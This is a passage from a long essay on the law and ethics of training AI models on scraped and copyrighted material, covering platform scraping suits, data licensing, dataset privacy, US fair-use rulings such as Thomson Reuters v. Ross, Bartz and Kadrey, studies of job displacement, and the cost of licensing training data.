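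This ruling decided only which court would hear the case. Some of Thompson's language rests on allegations that Reddit hasn't yet had to prove, though it sounds like a verdict against Anthropic. Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued for preemption again in the state court in August 2026.

Thompson and Alsup may disagree less than they seem to. Thompson asked whether Reddit's claims were equivalent to copyright claims, while Alsup asked whether enforcing X's terms would undermine the aims of copyright law. Alsup pointed out that a contract could undermine those aims even if it created a different kind of right. The state court could therefore agree with Thompson that Reddit's contract claim isn't a copyright claim and still find that it conflicts with copyright law.

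The outcome of Reddit's contract claim matters because fair use is a defence to copyright infringement but not to breach of contract. If Reddit wins, a developer could defeat every user's copyright claim by showing fair use and still be liable to Reddit, even though Reddit didn't write the posts.

Other recent rulings are mixed. In July 2026 a judge dismissed, for now, Google's complaint that the scraping company SerpApi had bypassed its defences. According to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*, Google hadn't plausibly alleged that the copyright owners had authorised those defences. But another judge let most of Reddit's suit against SerpApi go ahead, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*.

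### "Information monopolies"

In the LinkedIn case, the appeals court warned that platforms could create "information monopolies" if they were free to decide who may collect public data that they don't own. Alsup quoted this warning at the start of his ruling against X.

Suppose a million people have written ten million posts on a forum. No one owns the whole collection, and a researcher who wants to study it can't realistically ask a million people for permission. If the forum can forbid scraping, it controls the entire archive without having bought any of the posts. Users can't change this by agreeing to share, because the forum's terms would still forbid scraping even if a user wrote "anyone may train on this" under every post.

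A platform could use this power against a competitor, as hiQ said LinkedIn did, or against a critic. X sued two nonprofits that had scraped tweets to study hate speech. The appeals judges seemed sceptical of X's claims, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. A platform could also favour its own AI developer. Bright Data brought antitrust claims against X, alleging that X's terms created an illegal monopoly over public data and helped Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. According to MLex's *X Corp. must face US antitrust claims in data-scraping case, judge rules* (2025), X's terms barred its data customers from ever buying from a business that scraped X's public pages.

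Alsup allowed most of these claims to proceed in April 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *X Must Face AI Antitrust Lawsuit From Israeli Data Scraper*, 2025). But two months later, before Bright Data had proved that X had a monopoly, the companies reached a settlement in principle (Eslinger, *X Nears Deal In Contract, Antitrust Fight With Data Scraper*, 2025).

The monopoly argument, which critics of AI developers usually make for restricting scraping, here supports permitting it, and could help a large developer such as Anthropic against Reddit. Other sites probably do not offer a good substitute for Reddit's archive of ordinary people talking to each other, so anyone who would set aside a monopolist's interests may have to set aside Reddit's.

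But the courts could address their worry without setting anyone's interests aside. The order against LinkedIn still let it block attacks on its servers, and X could still sue over its server costs. Both courts limited only the platforms' power to keep others away from public pages. These rulings are much closer to Nozick's limit on the owner of the only water hole than to the argument from monopoly. The judges were also describing a risk, and hadn't measured either company's market power.

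LinkedIn replied that if platforms can't keep scrapers out by law, they will do it with passwords. X said that since July 2023 most of its content had been available only to people who log in. If the repair forum did the same, someone with a humming amplifier would no longer find the hobbyist's answer through a search engine. But letting platforms forbid scraping could also close off the web, by setting up what Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) calls "toll booths". It isn't clear which rule would leave more of the web open.

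### When the platform sells the posts

Platforms also sell what scrapers take. Before joining the stock market in March 2024, Reddit disclosed data-licensing deals worth $203 million in total, lasting two to three years. Reuters reported that one of them, with Google, was worth about $60 million a year. Reddit had roughly 17 billion posts and comments at the time, so the deals came to

$203,000,000 ÷ 17,000,000,000 ≈ $0.012 for each post or comment.

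Someone with 1,000 comments would have received about $12 if Reddit had passed on all the money. But users give Reddit a royalty-free licence, so it owes them nothing. *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a note in the Texas Law Review, says that platforms commonly license users' posts to AI firms or train their own models on them without paying the users. It says that paying each user separately would be impractical because there are so many of them.

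A platform that sells posts could still treat its users better than a scraper does. It can require buyers to delete posts that users have deleted, as Reddit says it does, and forbid buyers to identify anonymous users. The licensing money may also help keep the site running, which the hobbyist presumably wants.

A platform may sell access to its users' posts without having asked them. When Stack Overflow announced a deal with OpenAI in May 2024, some members tried to delete or deface their answers in protest. The site restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts. Alsup noted that X had no objection to people copying its users' posts "so long as it gets paid". In a statement that CTech quotes, Bright Data accused X of threatening users' privacy far more than scrapers do, by selling information that users consider private and not letting them opt out of many uses. Bright Data was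 defending its own business, but it is fair to ask whether a platform holds its paying customers to the limits that it accuses scrapers of ignoring.

A sale can even leave users with fewer legal rights than scraping does. The hobbyist can sue a scraper for copyright infringement because the scraper has no licence. If the forum sells the same post, the developer has a licence, because the hobbyist agreed to let the forum grant one. YouTube creators are suing ByteDance, TikTok's owner, for scraping millions of videos to train its models, and a judge refused to dismiss their case, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. Their copyright case would be much weaker if YouTube had licensed the videos to ByteDance under terms they had accepted.

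The right to sue is of little use to most people. An American hobbyist would have to register the copyright and then pay for a federal lawsuit over a few paragraphs. Butterick points out that an ordinary web writer is very unlikely to do this. He also predicts that a simpler claim, for breaking a promise implied by robots.txt, would fail because federal copyright law would preempt it.

Selling posts respects users more than scraping does only if the platform gives users something a scraper wouldn't, such as a way to refuse, a share of the money or a right to deletion that buyers must honour. *Training AI on User-Generated Content* proposes that US states use consumer protection law to make platforms get users' agreement first. Public pressure sometimes works as well. Adobe had to clarify its terms after customers thought, apparently wrongly, that it planned to train on their files.

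### Why privacy isn't ownership

None of these deals can settle the housebound neighbour's complaint, because the neighbour never owned the post. Similarly, a wedding photographer usually owns the copyright in the pictures. A guest in the background owns no rights in them, but could still be harmed if someone used a picture to find out where they live.

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) looked for personal information in the images that CommonPool links to. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images show people's résumés. By then people had downloaded CommonPool and its related datasets more than 2 million times.

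CommonPool's curators tried to protect people by using software to find and blur faces. In their own tests, the software found about 90.5% of faces, a rate that would miss 95 million out of every billion. Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million real faces in CommonPool. Anyone who downloads the images can also switch the blurring off. A model trained on a passport number won't necessarily reproduce it, but anyone who has the dataset can search for it directly.

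Copyright does not protect facts such as a passport number or a home address. If people owned all the facts about themselves, a corrupt official could forbid newspapers to report a bribe. Ownership would also give the wrong result when someone sells those facts. A novelist who sells the copyright in a book then has little reason to complain when the buyer prints it, but a person whose address reaches a stalker has the same complaint whether or not somebody paid for the address.

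Privacy law therefore depends on how people use information and what harm could follow, as in Europe's legitimate interests test. In *The Great Scrape* (2025), the legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that scraping personal data violates nearly all the main principles of privacy law, such as telling people what data is collected and using it only for the stated purpose. They reject the idea that anyone may take information because it is public. Many American privacy laws nevertheless exempt "publicly available" information, so Hong and colleagues think those laws protect people poorly against scraping.

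Platforms have reason to present a dispute about money as one about privacy, because Alsup suggested that copyright law wouldn't preempt a claim that really protected users' privacy. X added privacy allegations to its next complaint. Reddit's reliance on its users' personal data also helped it distinguish its case from a copyright claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit's Bid to Remand Anthropic Scraping Suit Has Tentative Nod* (2026). The platforms' privacy concerns may be sincere, but a platform that raises them should be willing to limit its own use of the same data.

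The person who puts something online may be neither its author nor the person it describes. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier image dataset, one of its creators replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible. People also post others' creative works, as happened with the pirated copies of Butterick's book. If a fan pastes a chapter of a novel into a Reddit comment, the fan can't give Reddit a licence to it, so Reddit has no licence to sell.

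## When a loss to competition counts as a wrong, in ethics and in fair use

Owning the copyright in a post doesn't protect its author from someone who writes a better one. If a retired engineer joined the repair forum and explained amplifiers more clearly than the radio hobbyist, the hobbyist might lose readers but would have no valid complaint against the engineer. Many creators who lose work to AI think their case is different.

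### Winning fairly and unfairly

John Stuart Mill considered losses like the hobbyist's in chapter 5 of *On Liberty* (1859). Whoever gets a job in an overcrowded profession, or does best in a competitive exam, gains at the expense of those who failed. Mill held that the losers have no legal or moral right to be protected from this, because people are better off overall when everyone can pursue their aims without worrying about disappointing others. He made an exception for people who win by methods that would harm the general interest if allowed, which he listed as "fraud or treachery, and force".

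Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984) distinguishes two meanings of "harm". It can mean a setback to someone's interests, or it can mean a wrong, which is treatment that violates their rights. When Feinberg says the law may prevent harm to others, he means setbacks that are also wrongs. A baker who loses half their customers to a better bakery suffers a setback but isn't wronged. If the new bakery won those customers by spreading a false rumour about rats, the baker is also wronged.

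A loss to a competitor may be a wrong if the competitor won by unfair means. If a developer was entitled to train on an illustrator's pictures, as Shoemaker thinks, losing clients to its image generator is an ordinary setback, but if the training wronged the illustrator, the lost clients are part of the damage. The illustrator can't prove they were wronged by showing how much income they lost, because they would lose the same amount either way.

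Some developer practices come close to Mill's list. Giving a crawler a false name to get past a site's block is a kind of fraud. Copying an open page under the crawler's real name is harder to classify. In 1918 the US Supreme Court extended the idea of unfair means in a case between two news agencies. The International News Service had taken war reports from the Associated Press's bulletins and early editions and sold them to rival newspapers. The court called this unfair competition, even though nobody owns the news, because the International News Service was trying to reap where it had not sown. Justice Brandeis dissented, arguing that facts are generally free for anyone to use once published.

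Later courts narrowed the rule until little was left of it, but many creators share the intuition behind it, that it is unfair to beat people with their own work. The intuition can't be right in general, since it is fair for the hobbyist to take repair jobs from the people who wrote the service manuals. It is more convincing when the winner needs the loser to keep producing, as the International News Service did.

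The same principle applies to developers. Google has no complaint about its shrinking share of business spending on models if its customers preferred Anthropic. It would have one if a rival had bribed an engineer for its model's weights. A developer might also have a complaint about how a rival treated other people. Suppose one developer pays $5 million to license novels, then loses its customers to another that saved the money by pirating them. The novelists are the main victims, but the honest developer has also lost unfairly, because its rival gained an advantage by cheating.

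Mill's principle depends on competition being good for people overall, and someone could deny that competition from AI is. If chatbots drove out the people whose new writing they are trained on, everyone might eventually be worse off. That would be a good reason to support writers with public money or to tax developers, but it wouldn't show that a developer had wronged any particular writer.

### What US law counts as market harm

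The fourth fair-use factor draws a similar line. In a 1994 case about a rap group's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court said that a savage parody, like a bad review, might destroy the demand for a song without causing any harm that copyright law recognises. The harm that counts comes from a copy taking the original's place in the market, including the market for adaptations that the owner might sell or license.

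It is less clear how this applies to AI, because a model may draw readers away from an author without giving them a copy of anything the author wrote. Judges in recent US cases have disagreed about it.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

ROSS, which copied Westlaw's headnotes to train its legal search engine, is the only one of these defendants that has lost on training. Each of its training memos contained a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. According to Montgomery-Reeves, when the contractor's staff based a question on a headnote, the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had already linked to that headnote. In effect, the engine learned from Westlaw's editors which passage answers which question. ROSS then advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw at a similar price, and some law firms switched.

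Bibas, the trial judge, originally wanted a jury to decide whether this was fair use. He thought ROSS might have created "a brand-new research platform that serves a different purpose than Westlaw". In February 2025 he changed his mind and rejected the defence himself. He considered two markets under the fourth factor, "legal-research platforms" and "data to train legal AIs" (quoted in Sookman, 2025). He counted harm to the second even though it was only a potential market.

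In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, the copyright scholar Sag (2025) objected that Bibas barely explained how ROSS's copying differed from copying that courts had allowed as a hidden step, such as Google's scanning of library books for its search tool.

The appeals court explained its decision more fully on 29 September 2026. It accepted that using headnotes to train an engine was "arguably" a little different from showing them to lawyers. But Seikouri's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* reports that the court called the use "minimally transformative, at best", because Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law and ROSS used them to build a product that does the same. Google's book search was different because it could lead people to buy the books, whereas ROSS wanted people to stop paying for Westlaw.

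The court also distinguished *Sega v. Accolade*, in which Accolade had to copy Sega's software to make compatible games. ROSS didn't have to copy headnotes, because it had about ten million judgments from which it could have written its own questions. Using the headnotes was only quicker, and the court held that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying".

ROSS pointed out that it had used only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, or roughly 22,000. (The courts ruled on 2,243 of these, where they thought no reasonable juror could doubt that ROSS had copied.) Bibas had counted the third factor in ROSS's favour because users never saw a headnote. The appeals court counted it against ROSS, reasoning that each headnote is a complete work and that ROSS had taken more than it needed. The fourth factor also went against ROSS, because it was building a substitute for Westlaw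 in Westlaw's own market.

If ROSS had paid lawyers to write all its questions from the judgments, its engine might have been about as good and won the same customers, but Thomson Reuters would have had no claim. So the court counted the loss of customers against ROSS only because ROSS had copied protected work to compete for them.

Some of ROSS's conduct fits Mill's exception better than the training does. Seikouri describes a footnote in which the court says ROSS tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's login after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms. One employee posed as a lawyer working alone, and another used a student account while hiding who employed him. The court said this counted against ROSS to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use. The court had already found against ROSS on the main factors, so the result would probably have been the same without the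 deceit.

It is uncertain how far the ruling reaches. In June, ROSS's lawyer told the judges that Bibas's decision "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution" (Third Circuit transcript, 2026). Montgomery-Reeves replied in effect that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case", and stressed that ROSS's engine wrote nothing new. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers still expect litigants to test the reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, the Copyright Alliance's Madigan (2026) also sees implications for generative AI cases.

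Critics think the court should have ruled for ROSS. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording if there are very few ways to express the idea. ROSS indicated in October that it would ask for a new hearing, according to MediaPost's *AI Company Plans To Seek New Hearing In Copyright Fight*.

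The ruling would help the hobbyist only partly. A chatbot that explains why amplifiers hum serves much the same purpose as the hobbyist's post, but its developer didn't set out to replace the forum, and the model does many other things. The hobbyist also sells nothing, so a court would find it harder to identify a market the developer had harmed.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

The authors who sued Anthropic in *Bartz* did sell their work. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It had also bought millions of printed books, often second-hand, cut off their bindings and scanned them. In June 2025 Judge Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but building a permanent library from pirated copies was not.

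The authors argued that Claude would help people write competing books, not that it had given users copies of theirs. Alsup answered this complaint with the comparison to schoolchildren. The authors also argued that Anthropic had deprived them of licence fees for training. Alsup replied that even if a market for such licences developed, copyright didn't entitle them to it.

This second argument is circular unless something else supports it. Authors lose a licence fee only if the developer needed a licence, which is what the court has to decide. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who quotes a line from a novel deprives the novelist of a quotation fee. Bibas had nevertheless counted this kind of loss against ROSS four months earlier.

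Anthropic settled the piracy claim before trial, agreeing in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. US law lets a jury award between $750 and $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so losing at trial could have cost Anthropic between about $360 million and $72 billion.

Anthropic paid the $3,000 per book for pirating the books, not for training on them. Under Alsup's ruling, it could legally have bought second-hand copies of the same books, scanned them and trained on them. At $15 a copy, that would have cost about $7 million, none of which would have gone to the authors. The settlement also covered only books that met certain conditions, including timely registration with the Copyright Office, so it paid nothing for forum posts.

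In Mill's terms, Alsup treated the piracy as an unfair method and the training as fair competition. That position is reasonable, but it gives little comfort to an author who worries mainly about the competing books.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey, sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, which Meta had also taken from pirate libraries. Two days after Alsup's decision, Chhabria ruled that Meta's training was fair use on the evidence before him. He found the training highly transformative and considered three ways it might have harmed the market for the books.

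The authors argued that Llama could reproduce parts of their books, but even in tests meant to make it do so, it produced no more than 50 words of any of them. They also claimed lost licence fees, but Chhabria rejected that argument as circular. He thought the third kind of harm, market dilution, was much more serious. A model that learns from books can help people produce huge numbers of new ones, which may take sales from the originals even if they don't copy a sentence.

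Chhabria thought dilution would hardly affect a famous novelist such as Agatha Christie, whose readers want her books in particular, but that it might stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. He wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because of what he called "a potentially endless stream of competing works". But the authors suing Meta had barely raised the argument and offered no meaningful evidence for it, so Meta won. Chhabria said the decision covered only those thirteen authors and didn't establish that Meta's training was lawful.

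| Possible market harm | Ross (2025 ruling) | Bartz | Kadrey |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product takes the original's place | Counted | Authors alleged no copied outputs | Not shown |
| The owner loses fees for training licences | Counted | Rejected | Rejected |
| New works flood the market | Not at issue | Rejected | Could count, but no evidence |

The U.S. Copyright Office had endorsed the dilution theory in its report the month before, while admitting that it was in uncharted territory. The natural objection is that copyright has never protected authors from new books that copy nothing protected from theirs. A romance novelist can't sue over the thousand other romances published the same month, even if their authors learned the genre from her books.

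Chhabria answers that a developer copies the books themselves to build a tool that can produce competing ones, which no human novelist does on such a scale. This makes the copying part of the cause of the novelist's loss. But if a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books could write just as many saleable romances, she would lose the same readers whether or not the developer had copied her work. The dilution theory therefore needs evidence that the copying made a difference, by making the competing books more numerous or more attractive.

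### The cases against OpenAI

In April 2025 a judicial panel brought together about a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. The plaintiffs include The New York Times, other newspapers, the Authors Guild and novelists, and more plaintiffs have joined since.

In its complaint, the Times describes more direct substitution than the plaintiffs could show in *Kadrey*. It says that ChatGPT could reproduce long passages of its articles almost word for word, and that people could get the recommendations of Wirecutter, its product-review site, without visiting, which costs the Times its commission on what they buy. OpenAI replied that the Times had got the long passages only by using contrived prompts that ordinary users wouldn't try.

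Stein allowed the main copyright claims to continue. In October 2025 he also refused to dismiss the novelists' claim that ChatGPT's answers infringed their copyrights. He thought a jury could find that its summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* was too similar to the book. He decided only that the claim was plausible and didn't rule on fair use.

The most important step for the fourth factor may be an evidence order that Stein upheld in January 2026, which required OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. These could show how often people ask for news they would otherwise have read on a newspaper's site, and how often the answers copy it. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had no comparable evidence. In September 2026, when the Justice Department filed its brief supporting OpenAI's view of training, Stein had not yet decided whether OpenAI's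 training was fair use.

### Where a developer's own losses come in

The fourth fair use factor concerns the market for the copied work, so a developer can't defend itself by proving that licences would cost it $100 million or that it would lose customers to a rival. *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that ROSS closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit. Nobody analysing the fourth factor weighed that closure against Westlaw's losses.

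A developer's loss can matter indirectly, because courts also consider the public benefit of the copying. A developer may therefore argue that people would lose a useful model if it had to stop. ROSS argued that its engine would give people better access to the law, but the court still ruled against it. The loss can also matter after a court finds infringement. A judge who considers ordering a developer to withdraw its model must compare the hardship to both sides and ask whether the order would serve the public, and may instead award only damages.

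The fourth factor would directly count a developer's lost sales if someone copied a work the developer owned. For example, if a rival copied OpenAI's software, OpenAI would be in Thomson Reuters's position.

The argument from monopoly adds little in a fair-use case, because the fourth factor already gives no direct weight to a defendant's losses, whatever the defendant's size. Market power is more clearly relevant when the copyright owner has it and the defendant raises the defence of copyright misuse.

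### How much work AI has displaced

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested how well AI can replace writers in an experiment they published in October 2025. They asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. They gave the same task to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The writers and 131 ordinary readers then compared pairs of passages without knowing who or what had written them.

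At first the AI systems had only instructions and examples. The expert readers strongly preferred the human passages, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for the quality of AI writing, where 1 would mean no preference. The ordinary readers had mixed views. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on each author's complete works. The experts now preferred the AI passages, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for how well they matched the author's style. Ordinary readers shifted in the same direction. The median cost was $81 per author, which the researchers put at 99.7% less than a professional writer would charge.

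This is good evidence that training on an author's books can produce a strong competitor to that author. But readers judged short passages, and a novel has to hold their attention for several hundred pages. Nobody bought anything, so the experiment didn't measure lost sales. It also tested models trained specifically on one author, so it is weaker evidence about a general model in which that author's books are a tiny part of the data.

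Hui, Reshef and Zhou measured actual losses among freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for short-term jobs. After ChatGPT came out, freelancers in writing and similar occupations got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than they would have if they had followed the trend in less exposed occupations. Freelancers who make pictures also had losses after image generators came out. Having a record of good work didn't protect freelancers from these losses.

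Demirci, Hannane and Zhu studied more than a million job adverts on a large freelance platform between July 2021 and July 2023. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, adverts for work it could easily do, mainly writing and programming, fell by 21% relative to adverts for more manual work. Image generators led to a 17% relative fall in adverts for graphic design and 3D modelling.

These estimates could differ partly because the first study followed people who already had work on the platform, and they may have kept their existing clients while newcomers found fewer openings. Both depend on the assumption that exposed and unexposed occupations would otherwise have followed similar trends, which may not hold exactly because demand for online work was settling down after the pandemic. Some clients may also have moved to other platforms. But the two estimates are in the same direction, and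 the models studied were much weaker than today's.

Website owners have lost visitors too. The Pew Research Center analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Participants clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of Google searches that showed an AI summary and in 15% of those that didn't. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of the searches that showed one. Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of question than others, so the summaries may not explain the whole difference.

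In January 2026 the Reuters Institute published figures from the analytics company Chartbeat for more than 2,500 news sites. Visits from Google search had fallen by 33% worldwide in the year to November 2025, and by 38% in the United States. The American figure probably exaggerates the effect of AI, because the year started in the month of a presidential election, when people look for more news than usual.

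For forums, the best comparison comes from countries where ChatGPT was hard to use. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, and with mathematics forums, because early versions of ChatGPT were bad at mathematics. They estimated that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow by about 25% within six months. This suggests that chatbots sped up a decline that had already begun.

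### Losses that AI would have caused anyway

None of the studies of freelancers or websites measures how much people lost because a developer trained on their own work. Suppose, for example, that an illustrator's yearly income depends on which image generators exist.

| Image generators available | Illustrator's income |
|---|---|
| None | $50,000 |
| Trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright pictures | $40,000 |
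| Trained on everyone's pictures except the illustrator's | $33,000 |
| Trained on everyone's pictures | $31,000 |

AI as a whole costs the illustrator $19,000 a year. Only $2,000 of this comes from training on the illustrator's own pictures, because without them clients would have used a slightly different generator. Unlicensed training on everyone's pictures accounts for $9,000, the difference between $40,000 and $31,000. The illustrator would have lost the other $10,000 even if every developer had respected every copyright.

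Even if unlicensed training is wrong, the $10,000 is an ordinary competitive loss, like a weaver's loss to the power loom. The illustrator may deserve help with it, but not because a developer took anything from them. Choosing between the $2,000 and the $9,000 is harder. An individual who sues over their own pictures seems to have a claim only to the $2,000. But if every creator reasons this way, developers together can cause a large loss that nobody can hold them responsible for. Creators face the same problem when they bargain separately over a fair share of a model's value.

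Fair-use law tends to favour the larger figure, the loss caused by all developers together. In the parody case, the Supreme Court said that judges should consider what would happen to the market if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. A judge could therefore ask what would happen to illustrators if every developer trained without a licence, though an illustrator's damages might still depend on what the developer being sued did to that illustrator.

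The freelance studies estimate something like the whole $19,000, because they compare a world with AI to an estimate of one without it. Chakrabarty and colleagues come closer to estimating the $2,000, since they compared AI writing with and without dedicated training on an author's books. Their results suggest that this part of the loss could be large for a writer or artist whom people want to imitate, such as Rutkowski. None of these studies estimates the gap between licensed and unlicensed generators, which is the hardest to measure.

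News sites' loss of visits is largely a separate issue from training. When someone reads Google's AI summary of this morning's news and doesn't click through, the site loses a visit because Google retrieved its article, not because Google trained a model on it. A ban on unlicensed training would leave most of this loss in place, while the controls that the CMA ordered are aimed at it directly.

The hobbyist's own posts make practically no difference to the chatbot, but the forum may still lose most of its visitors because the chatbot learned from all such posts together. The hobbyists hold the copyrights but have no sales to lose, and the forum doesn't hold the copyrights, so the fourth factor fits neither of them well.

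## What a duty to ask would cost developers, and whom it would favour

Some critics of copyright think a duty to ask permission would protect the biggest AI developers, the ones it is meant to restrain, by making data expensive for everyone else. A smaller developer might have a valid complaint about such a rule, though it would have none about losing customers to a better model.

### Why permission might favour the largest firms

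Carrier and Slater argue that requiring licences would keep new developers out, partly because owners are hard to find. No register lists every copyrighted work, and web pages move or disappear. People who comment on Reddit or a local newspaper's site own the rights to their comments. Most books still in copyright are out of print, and the publishing contract may not show whether the author or the publisher can license the book for training, because neither had training in mind when they signed.

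Meta and Google could avoid much of the burden of a duty to ask. Their terms already let them train on what people post on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, which have more than a billion users each. Google has also spent hundreds of millions of dollars scanning 40 million books. A newcomer would have to negotiate for similar material or do without it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, points out that an owner may also refuse to sell to a competitor at any price, as Thomson Reuters refused ROSS. Getty asked a court to order the image generator Stable Diffusion destroyed, and soon afterwards launched its own generator, trained on its own pictures.

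Craig expects much the same result. In the Canadian Bar Association interview *Carys Craig on generative AI and the dangers of the copyright trap*, Craig says that nobody could identify and clear the rights in billions of works, that some developers would hide what they had trained on, and that the lawful market would belong to "one or two big players, with lots of lawyers".

Recent history partly supports this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic started without a search engine, a social network or a library of scanned books, and by Menlo's estimate each now earns more than Google from selling businesses access to models. They trained their models largely on text they hadn't licensed. If every developer had needed permission in 2020, Google might have kept its lead. A duty that began now and applied only to future training would come too late to hold back OpenAI or Anthropic, which can afford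 licences. It would mostly burden developers trying to catch up with them.

### The reply that weak rights favour them too

Copyhype (2025), a blog about copyright, replies that Carrier and Slater treat creators differently from everyone else who supplies AI developers. Developers pay for engineers, chips and electricity, and nobody suggests that chips should be free so that start-ups can compete.

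Copyhype also argues that licensing looks impossible partly because the leading developers hardly tried it. Meta began seeking licences for books, but gave up after it found that most of the works it wanted were on LibGen, a pirate site, and referred the matter to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described licensing as a "legal/practice/business slog". Licensing agencies and standard contracts had little chance to develop while the main potential buyers were taking the material for free.

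Unlicensed data can be expensive as well. Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and it spent tens of millions of dollars scanning books of its own and kept the collection's existence secret. Copyhype notes that few new companies could do this. Carrier and Slater use the same expense to argue the opposite, that banning pirated books would leave newcomers far behind Google. Much of the expense is wasteful because each firm scans the same books and keeps the scans to itself. If one company could sell a licensed set of scans to every developer, the others would not have to scan the books themselves.

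Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy*, makes a more general version of this argument, which Copyhype quotes from a draft. If nobody can own data, nobody can charge for it, so only firms with other income can afford to produce it. A search company can pay for a huge video collection with its advertising revenue. A small company that only compiles reliable medical texts would probably fail if developers could copy its work for free. Weak rights could therefore make the industry more concentrated.

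That seems plausible for material that is expensive to produce. It matters less for the radio hobbyist, who wrote the answer for free and would probably have done so whatever the law was. Owners can also protect some data through contracts or secrecy, as Anthropic did with its scans.

### What each side has to assume

Much of the disagreement comes down to how much it costs to find an owner and what the owner would then charge.

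If finding a web page's author and getting an answer cost $2, doing so for the 3.15 billion pages in Olmo 3's final mix would cost $6.3 billion, before any fees to authors. Hardly any newcomer could pay that. If a clearinghouse did the work once for 20 developers and split the bill equally, each would owe $315 million. If it charged in proportion to revenue instead, a start-up would owe very little.

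Carrier and Slater therefore have to assume that developers would mostly clear rights separately or pay large fixed fees. Copyhype has to assume that intermediaries would appear and serve small customers as well as the richest ones. The International Center for Law & Economics agrees that licensing work by work would be impossible at this scale, and notes that some experts propose a central clearinghouse instead. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) takes a middle position. It warns that separate deals create "a network of private pipelines" that favours wealthy firms, but blames this on the lack of standard terms of access.

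A clearinghouse is cheap only because it doesn't look for every author. It either leaves out authors who haven't registered or licenses their work without asking them, so cheaper permission systems do less for people who want to be asked.

High costs don't always keep competitors out for good, either. Truth on the Market's *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* argues that only durable barriers matter in antitrust law, and that a cost alone doesn't qualify. The journal article it summarises, *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, claims that the right kind of data matters more than vast amounts of user data. If so, Meta and Google would gain less from their users' posts than Carrier and Slater fear.

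The effect of a licence fee also depends on the rest of a developer's budget. If a developer spends $10 billion on computing, a $500 million fee for data would hardly change who can compete with it, since very few firms can raise the $10 billion. A developer that spends $5 million to train a small model for nurses couldn't pay even a tenth of that fee. A fixed fee would therefore harm small and specialised developers most, while a charge on revenue would harm them much less.

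### How good a model can be without unlicensed text

Licences would matter less if developers could build good models from text that anyone may already use. To test whether they can, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collected about 7.6 terabytes of text from 30 sources. They used only works in the public domain and works whose licences let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose. The sources include patents, court judgments, scientific papers, old books, Wikipedia, software and the StackExchange question-and-answer sites. Filtering reduced the collection to 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens.

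Ordinary web pages supplied little of this. The researchers searched 52 of Common Crawl's archives for pages with an open-licence notice. Because a notice may cover only one picture on a page, they checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand. After filtering, they had 6.9 million pages. Olmo 3's final mix used about 460 times as many.

They used the collection to train two versions of a model called Comma, each with 7 billion weights. They trained one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion, which required repeating some of the text for both. They then compared the versions with models of the same size trained on equal amounts of unlicensed text, using 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. The first version averaged 54.7%, against 53.4% for Meta's original Llama and 54.5% for OpenLLaMA, its best rival. The second averaged 57.4%, ahead of Llama 2 at 55.8% but behind an early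 DeepSeek model at 58.8%.

Those rivals came out in 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a similar-sized Alibaba model that was current when the researchers published in June 2025, averaged 71.3%. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, which may explain most of the gap. But a developer limited to openly licensed text can't easily train for that long, because it would run out of new material. The longer Comma run already repeated some sources up to 16 times.

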